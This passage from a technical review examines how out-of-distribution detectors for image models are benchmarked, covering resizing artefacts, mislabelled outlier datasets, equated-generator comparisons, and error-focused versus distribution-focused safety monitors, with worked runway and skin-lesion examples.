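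DoS may have lost its reference data in the same way. In the main table, its results are within 0.023 of likelihood's on every pair, and both fail on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Heng and colleagues list 0.955 for DoS on that pair, a result from earlier work that used a different generative model.

### Is it fair to withhold retraining?

Li and colleagues reasonably use one model per table, because they want to measure how well a detector works on a new in-distribution set without retraining, which takes a lot of data and computing. Plain likelihood can adapt only through retraining, so its low average is a fair measure of its performance in that setting.

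MSMA can adapt to new images without retraining. Like DiffPath, it only has to fit a small density to them. A comparison that gives the new images to UFCOD but not to MSMA measures the effect of having those images, and provides little evidence about which detector uses them better.

The claim that UFCOD needs about 500 times fewer examples leaves out the data used to train its generator. It compares UFCOD's roughly 100 reference images with the 50,000 to 163,000 images used to train the baselines, but UFCOD's generator was itself trained on about 163,000 CelebA images. The reduction applies to each new in-distribution set once the generator has been trained, and other detectors may achieve it too. Rouzoumka and colleagues' detector, CFS, had an average AUROC of 0.887 both with 100 reference images and with the full bank.

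### Resizing errors

Image processing can make datasets differ in ways unrelated to their content. Heng and colleagues found this with a generator trained on 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet pictures. CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures are 32 × 32, so enlarging them to fit the generator makes them blurry. CelebA and Textures pictures are larger than 64 × 64, so they stay sharp when shrunk to fit. A detector can then separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA by blur alone.

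The correction is to shrink the larger pictures to the size of the smaller ones, then enlarge both sets, so that every picture has the same kind of blur.

| AUROC, DiffPath with an ImageNet generator | Direct resizing | Corrected resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
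| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Average over 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The first row doesn't change because the pictures in both datasets start at the same size. All seven pairs that combine a small-picture dataset with a large-picture one scored at least 0.998 before the correction. Without the correction, the ImageNet generator would have seemed better than the CelebA generator, which averaged 0.931.

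Swapping the datasets doesn't expose this error. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the two uncorrected AUROCs sum to 1.997. This is excellent relative detection in the sense that the detector separates a bank of blurry pictures from a set of sharp ones, but it doesn't show whether the detector can tell objects from faces.

### Equating the generator

*Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* proposes a protocol for comparing diffusion-based detectors. Rouzoumka and colleagues give every method the same generator, image processing, data splits and noise levels, and count how many times each method runs the generator per image.

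Noise levels need some care because different generators describe them differently. Some use a step number, and others use a continuous scale. The protocol translates both into

λ = log(a² / b²),

where a is the weight of the picture in the noisy mixture and b is the weight of the noise. If a² = 0.9 and b² = 0.1, then λ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. For a generator that uses the ratio σ = b/a, the same mixture has σ = 1/3. The choice of level can make or break a detector. CFS, which compares activations inside the generator with those for the bank, averaged 0.887 at a low noise level and 0.497 at a high one.

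The table shows averages over the 12 pairs for two generator designs, improved diffusion and EDM. GEPC tests whether the generator treats a flipped or rotated picture consistently with the original.

| Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 data, improved diffusion | CIFAR-10 data, EDM | CelebA data, improved diffusion | CelebA data, EDM | Generator runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 | 364 |
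| GEPC | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 | 8 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 | 10 |
| MSMA | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 10 |
| CFS | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 | 1 |

MSMA is slightly ahead of DiffPath in all four settings, but 0.448 behind it in the main table of *Geometry over Density*. Changing the generator's design also affects the results, even when the training data is still CIFAR-10. GEPC gains 0.158 from such a change, which is more than the gap between many published methods.

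DDPM-OOD also gets a bank here, but uses it only to rescale each reconstruction error before combining the errors. Rescaling a single error doesn't change the ranking, so the bank has little effect, and the detector's AUROCs on swapped pairs still sum to between 1.00 and 1.03 with the CIFAR-10 generators. Giving a detector a bank therefore doesn't guarantee that its ranking will depend on the bank.

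Testing every method under the same conditions may put some at a disadvantage. DiffPath averaged 0.829 here with an improved-diffusion generator trained on CelebA, well below the 0.931 that Heng and colleagues report. The adapted version summarises the path differently and fits a simpler density, so part of the gap could come from the adaptation. CFS also did better when nearest-neighbour distance replaced its simple score, with its average rising from 0.886 to 0.910 with one generator and from 0.916 to 0.950 with the other. A comparison should therefore state how each method summarises its bank, and ideally include results under each method's original settings as well as the shared ones.

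Even a shared encoder can favour one detector over another. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the particular combination of detector and classifier accounts for 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either the detector or the classifier explains alone. Several detectors perform best or nearly best with the standard training recipe, probably because their designers developed them on it.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also finds that detector rankings depend on the network and on how different the outliers are. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes work best on near-OOD data, and scores based on distances in feature space become more competitive as the outliers get more distant. With fine-tuned vision transformers, methods based on reconstruction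 or on leftover features work best. The paper ranks the detectors in each test and reports groups whose ranks are statistically indistinguishable, rather than naming one winner from an average.

### Mislabelled outliers

An outlier dataset may contain in-distribution examples. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random pictures from each dataset commonly used as outliers for ImageNet. It counted a picture as in-distribution if it contained an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, even in the background.

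| Outlier dataset | Share of pictures with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these pictures come from categories that overlap with ImageNet's. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Others happen to contain an ImageNet object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

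These errors can penalise the better model. Given a picture of a flying fox in front of some oranges, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges. Oranges are an ImageNet category, but the benchmark counted the high confidence as a failure to detect an outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted that as a success.

Species pictures that contain ImageNet objects also limit what a perfect detector could achieve. Suppose that these pictures, 57% of Species, score just like ImageNet test images, and that the detector ranks all the others correctly. A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images would still accept 0.95 × 57% ≈ 54% of Species, so the best possible FPR95 would be 54%. The best possible AUROC would be 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72.

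When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled pictures from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for the highest class probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points respectively. The mislabelled pictures had therefore made both detectors look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

The hand-checked NINCO dataset, built in response, has 5,879 pictures in 64 categories and excludes any picture with even a possible ImageNet object. This definition of out-of-distribution suits an ImageNet classifier, which might correctly name an object in the background. It is less obviously right for a relative detector that compares whole pictures. If the bank contains close-up photographs of oranges, a user might well want the detector to flag a picture of a bat with some oranges behind it.

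### Outliers in training and tuning data

The encoder may have learned to recognise the outlier categories, and even the test's outlier pictures themselves, during pretraining. Five of the datasets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked take their pictures from ImageNet-21k, which developers often use for pretraining.

This makes the labels wrong for absolute detection, because the "outliers" are in-distribution for the pretraining stage. The labels are still right for relative detection, since the bank doesn't contain those categories, but the result may not extend to outliers the encoder was not trained on. DiffPath's success on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA with a generator trained on the faces suggests how large the advantage from training on the outliers can be.

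Evaluations can limit the overlap by restricting the classifiers or the test data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses only classifiers trained on ImageNet itself. NINCO takes just one of its 64 categories from ImageNet-21k and 35 from Species, a dataset designed to exclude ImageNet-21k categories.

A more serious error occurs when the outlier category is also in the bank. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier on 100 categories and fills the bank with examples from all of them, and a benchmark then designates 20 of them as outliers. A good detector will accept inputs from those 20 categories because they match the bank, so its AUROC will be poor.

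*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) proposes a test for this leak. The tester trains a linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposed outliers from the other categories in the encoder's features. If the classifier is almost perfect but the best unsupervised detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the outlier category was probably in the training data and the bank. The near-perfect separation shows that the features contain the necessary information, so a lack of information can't explain the detector's failure. In controlled trials, the test identified 18 of 20 leaks and correctly cleared 31 of 32 clean cases. A detector poorly suited to the features could produce the same pattern, so a tester should check the training data before discarding a benchmark.

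Outlier data can also influence a detector through tuning. A tester who picks a threshold or other settings using the same outliers as the final test will overestimate how well the detector handles new ones. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) avoid this in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* by using three datasets. One is in-distribution, the second supplies outliers for choosing the settings, and the third supplies different outliers for the final test. They ran each method on 308 combinations of datasets, reusing the same classifiers across methods, and found that the usual two-dataset tests gave over-optimistic results.

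### A protocol

The following steps would prevent or expose most of these problems:

1. State what data trained the encoder, what the bank contains, which datasets form the test pair, and which outliers, if any, helped to choose the settings.
2. Give every detector that can use a bank the same one, and replace it when the in-distribution set changes. List detectors that can't use a bank separately.
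3. Use the same encoder and image processing for every detector, then repeat the comparison with at least one other encoder.
4. Test each pair in both directions, and report the individual results as well as the average.
5. Separate the matched results from the cross-source ones, and note when the encoder trained on the outliers.
6. Repeat the test with an untrained encoder.
7. Check the outlier set for in-distribution content and for overlap with the encoder's training data.

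The fifth step affects how to interpret UFCOD's headline average of 0.937 over 12 pairs. The paper presents all 12 as cross-domain tests, but UFCOD's generator was trained on CelebA, so the four pairs with CelebA as the in-distribution set are matched. UFCOD averages 0.996 on those four and 0.908 on the eight cross-source pairs.

The untrained encoder in the sixth step controls for accidental differences between the datasets. If a network with random weights separates the datasets almost perfectly, blur or some other simple property of the files may be enough to tell them apart, and the detector's success isn't evidence that the encoder learned anything useful in training.

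This control would be useful for the 0.962 average that Rouzoumka and colleagues report for CFS with an ImageNet generator, outside their equated comparison. That average includes 0.994 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the pair on which DiffPath fell from 0.999 to 0.502 after the resizing correction. Rouzoumka and colleagues call the face dataset CelebA32, which suggests that they shrank the faces to 32 × 32 first and so avoided the error. Repeating the evaluation with an untrained network would test this directly.

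### The protocol applied to CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The equated results from Rouzoumka and colleagues cover most of these steps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both datasets have 32 × 32 pictures, so resizing can't favour either, and house numbers don't overlap with CIFAR-10's categories. The bank always comes from the in-distribution set. These are the results for improved-diffusion generators:

| Test | Generator trained on | DDPM-OOD | MSMA | DiffPath | CFS |
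|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 (matched) | 0.132 | 0.646 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (the outliers) | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CelebA (neither) | 0.094 | 0.766 | 0.952 | 0.828 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA (neither) | 0.928 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.903 |

Someone who tested only SVHN vs CIFAR-10 would conclude that all four detectors work well. In the other direction, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, DDPM-OOD ranks most house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images, even with a bank of CIFAR-10 images. It isn't a good absolute detector either. With the CIFAR-10 generator, an absolute detector should score near 1 in the first row and near 0 in the second, but DDPM-OOD does almost the opposite.

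The table doesn't include a generator trained on SVHN or an untrained one, but Heng and colleagues report results for both with their own version of DiffPath. The SVHN generator scored 0.991 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where its training data matches the in-distribution data, and 0.742 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The untrained network scored 0.665 and 0.338 on the same tests. Part of the success on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 therefore requires no training, while success in the other direction is better evidence that the generator has learned useful features.

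The choice between DiffPath and CFS depends on the generator. With improved diffusion generators, the two are practically tied in the matched test, and DiffPath is ahead in both directions when the generator is trained on CelebA. With EDM generators, CFS is ahead in all four tests. For example, with a bank of CIFAR-10 images and a generator trained on faces, DiffPath detects house numbers better with improved diffusion (0.952 against 0.828), while CFS detects them better with EDM (0.879 against 0.817).

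## Does being out of distribution predict that the model will fail?

Models often make larger errors on out-of-distribution inputs than on familiar ones, but not always. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested this with neural networks that predict material properties such as stiffness. They trained each network without some group of materials, such as carbides, and compared its errors on that group with its errors on familiar materials. The errors were larger on the unfamiliar group in only 153 of the 264 combinations of property, network and group. In the other 111, a perfect absolute detector would have flagged the unfamiliar materials even though the network's errors on them were no larger than on familiar ones.

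The 15 detectors in the study performed close to chance, with average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Where the model did make larger errors on the unfamiliar group, detectors based on distance or density tended to work better as the difference in error grew. A user can't rely on this in advance, because measuring the difference requires the true properties of the unfamiliar materials.

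### What users want from a detector

A user may want to catch a model's errors, keep a system within its approved use, or notice that its inputs have changed. The definition of a correct flag depends on the aim.

| Aim | A flag is correct if | Matching question |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | the model's answer is wrong | Neither |
| Stay within approved use | the input is outside that use | Relative, with a bank of approved inputs |
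| Notice a change | the input differs from earlier data | Absolute if the earlier data trained the model, otherwise relative |

A model's approved use can differ from its training distribution even when engineers try to match them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The researchers defined its approved use partly by the aircraft's distance, angle of approach and tilt. Only 64% of the available training pictures met these conditions, so the researchers removed the rest before training. They also checked the conditions in operation by applying simple rules to position data, which requires no bank of reference data.

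### Judging a monitor by the model's errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, argues that safety monitors should aim to catch errors. It defines the scope of a model f as the inputs that the model gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}.

A perfect monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. A perfect absolute detector can reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

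Guérin and colleagues also object that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. Their classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 94%, and it fell to 80% when they doubled the brightness, 55% when they tripled it and 38% when they quadrupled it. It isn't obvious how much brightening should make an image count as out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can check whether each answer is right.

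To see how much the choice of target matters, they simulated a perfect absolute detector by using the test labels to flag every outlier and nothing else. They ran 54 tests, using two classifiers on each of 27 pairs of datasets. The outliers were pictures from new categories, altered pictures (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial examples, which have small changes designed to cause errors.

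With new categories, the perfect detector flagged only pictures that the classifier got wrong, because a classifier can't output a category it doesn't have. The median share of errors the detector caught was still below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar pictures. With altered pictures and adversarial examples, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

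The share of errors an absolute detector catches depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 familiar pictures wrong. If it also receives 1,000 pictures from new categories, a perfect absolute detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If it receives only 20 such pictures, the detector catches 20 of 70 errors, or 29%. Benchmarks with many outliers can therefore make absolute detection look like better protection against errors than it would be in ordinary use.

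The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on the 54 tests. One of them, Outside-the-Box, stores the range of each feature in the training data and flags inputs outside those ranges. It caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors but not the largest share of outliers. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites later studies that also found that methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection are generally weaker at catching errors.

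A bank for absolute detection should include training examples that the model misclassifies, since they come from the training distribution, but a bank for catching errors should leave them out. When Guérin and colleagues removed them from the bank in a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of flags that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but requires no new data or changes to the classifier.

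### Do detectors measure distribution membership?

Guérin and colleagues question the goal of detecting whether an input comes from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors don't measure this. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a confidence-based detector measures how unsure the classifier is about which category to choose. Either result can differ from the answer to the absolute question.

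A classifier's features can't separate out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones when training gives the classifier no reason to learn the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It was 95% accurate on its own categories, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

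Even when the features contain the difference, we may not know which of them the detector should use. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful feature directions in four ImageNet classifiers, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But they needed the outliers to find those directions, and the best directions for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

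They estimate the best possible result by training a linear classifier on labelled in-distribution and out-of-distribution features. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult near-OOD dataset was still below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear classifier can't.

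Confidence-based detectors fail in a different way, because a classifier's confidence can be low on in-distribution pictures. Many ImageNet pictures, for example, show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such pictures as the in-distribution set, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6 against new categories. The classifiers were also about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet category, as on ImageNet pictures.

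Whether these are failures depends on the user's aim. Flagging an ambiguous ImageNet picture is a mistake in a test of distribution membership, but it may prevent a wrong answer. Confidently labelling a dog as a cat is a failure under either standard.

Across 14 models and three outlier datasets, detection using the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Mislabelled test pictures may explain some of this, since one of the datasets was Textures, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found labelling errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that removing mislabelled pictures from 11 outlier datasets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. However, it also introduces a harder dataset on which every combination it tested of 21 detectors and several models had an FPR95 of at least 64.4%.

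Li, Lu and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to extend their criticism to generative models. The in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers have mean 2 and the same variance. Suppose a detector flags points with low density under a normal curve centred on μ.

| Centre of the model's curve | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
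|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 (the true density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| μ far below zero | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The left-hand results support their point that a worse model of the data can be a better detector. But the right-hand column shows that the wrong curve helps only if the outliers are on the expected side. A user who doesn't know where the outliers will be has good reason to prefer the true density.

The argument is therefore more convincing for classifiers than for generative models. The conference version has a narrower title, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*.

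*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds to Li, Lu and colleagues and largely supports them. In 19 tests where no training category was counted as an outlier, a classifier trained with outlier labels separated outliers from inliers with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The paper also found that some benchmarks do count a training category as an outlier, but it treats this as a separate problem that better test design can fix.

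Li, Lu and colleagues also tested some proposed remedies. Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of example outliers improved detection of most new categories, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the test outliers resembled those in training. The researchers recommend deciding first whether a model should flag a change or cope with it, and suggest that coping may be the better goal for images from a different hospital.

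### Labels that depend on the model

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose making that decision for each image based on whether the deployed model classifies it correctly. The detector should accept images the model classifies correctly, such as a correctly classified painting of a dog, and reject those it misclassifies, even photographs from the training distribution. It should also reject every image from a new category.

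This settles the dispute over blurred and restyled pictures, but the correct label for an image now depends on the model. These are the shares of four ImageNet variants that a detector should reject, calculated from the accuracies that Averly and Chao report:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | CLIP, large vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs | 27.6% | 40.5% | 24.2% |
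| Sketches | 75.9% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| Paintings and other renditions | 63.8% | 39.4% | 12.3% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 100% | 77.2% | 29.3% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller CLIP model changes the correct label for at least 24% of the paintings and other renditions. A developer would have to relabel the test set and check the detector again after every model update. Comparing detectors across models also becomes harder, because each model has different errors to find.

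Fixed labels can also give misleading results. If a benchmark counts all the renditions as outliers, a detector based on the highest class probability wrongly accepts 71.6% of them with ResNet-50 and 96.1% with the large CLIP model. The CLIP result looks worse mainly because that model recognises most of the pictures.

Averly and Chao compared five scores. The highest class probability was the best at finding errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures with every model they tried, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on the altered datasets. No score was consistently best for new categories. These results fit the criticism by Li, Lu and colleagues, since a measure of uncertainty about the label may be better suited to finding errors than to detecting a change in distribution.

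The definition also counts a lucky guess as acceptable, and relabelling can't fix that. A classifier with two categories could be right about half the time on pictures too blurred to read. A test designed for a different problem might reject such guesses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses inputs that look valid and get a confident answer even though the internal features the model relies on are missing. Its test discards the answer whenever those features are missing.

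### Reasons to keep distribution-based tests

Guérin and colleagues point out that it is easy to calculate how well a monitor catches errors on a labelled benchmark. After deployment, labels may arrive months later or never. An error monitor can still run without labels, but nobody can measure how many errors it misses on the new inputs. Testing whether the inputs have changed requires only the inputs.

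A system should also refuse some inputs regardless of how accurate the model is on them. The banking assistant should decline cooking questions even if its recipes are excellent. Dario and colleagues take the same position in aviation, excluding inputs outside the approved use even if the model would be right.

They tested three monitors on the runway model. The first checked whether the aircraft's position was within the approved use. The second, the distribution monitor, flagged pictures with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges compared with the training data. The third, the error monitor, compared the model's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures.

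| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Share of rejected pictures with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | 20.5% | 22% |
| Distribution | 19.1% | 21% |
| Error | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 24% |

Rejecting pictures at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the approved-use and distribution monitors hardly predicted errors. Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because each adds to the number of errors caught. But rejecting more pictures at random would also catch more errors, so this is weak evidence that the first two monitors help with ordinary pictures.

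The results were very different when the researchers added strong random noise to the pictures. The runway model made errors on 81.6% of them. The distribution monitor rejected every noisy picture, while the error monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. With the mildest noise, the distribution monitor still rejected almost every picture, although the model was right 68% of the time. Rejecting so many pictures is acceptable if noisy pictures are rare, but not if every picture from a new camera has some noise.

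The distribution monitor also never uses the runway model, so a fault that distorts the model's features can't affect it. Dario and colleagues recommend running it before the error monitor, which then mainly handles pictures that look normal. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly argues for evaluating a classifier on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because most studies still test error detection and out-of-distribution detection separately.

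### A skin-lesion classifier at a new hospital

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of skin as either a harmless mole or a melanoma. Its training images all came from adults at one hospital, and its approved use covers moles and melanomas in adults. A second hospital, which has a different camera, sends 1,000 images.

| Images from the new hospital | Number | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
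|---|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanomas in adults | 880 | 792 | 88 |
| Moles in children | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Rashes | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Assume that the new camera produces images unlike any in the training data, and that the user counts this as a change in distribution. The relative detector's bank holds approved images from many cameras, including the new one. If each detector works perfectly, the results are:

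| Criterion | Images flagged | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: unlike the training data | 1,000 | 163 | 837 |
| Relative: outside the approved use | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| Model-specific: the answer is wrong | 163 | 163 | 0 |

The absolute detector correctly detects that the images have changed, but using it to reject them would make the classifier useless at the new hospital. The relative detector accepts images from the new camera and rejects images of children's moles and of rashes, but it misses 88 errors on approved images. The model-specific detector flags all the errors but accepts 45 images of children, which are outside the approved use.

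Now suppose the developer retrains the classifier with adult images from the new hospital, and its errors on adults fall from 88 to 30. Because the adult images now match the training data, the absolute detector should flag only the 120 images of children and rashes. The relative detector should still flag the same 120. The model-specific detector should flag 105 images instead of 163.

The hospital wouldn't know about the 163 errors on the first day, because doctors wouldn't yet have confirmed the diagnoses. An absolute detector could reveal the camera problem immediately. Doctors could then check a random sample of 200 images to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. If they found that the classifier worked well on children, the hospital could seek approval for that use, but the relative detector should keep rejecting children's images until it is approved.
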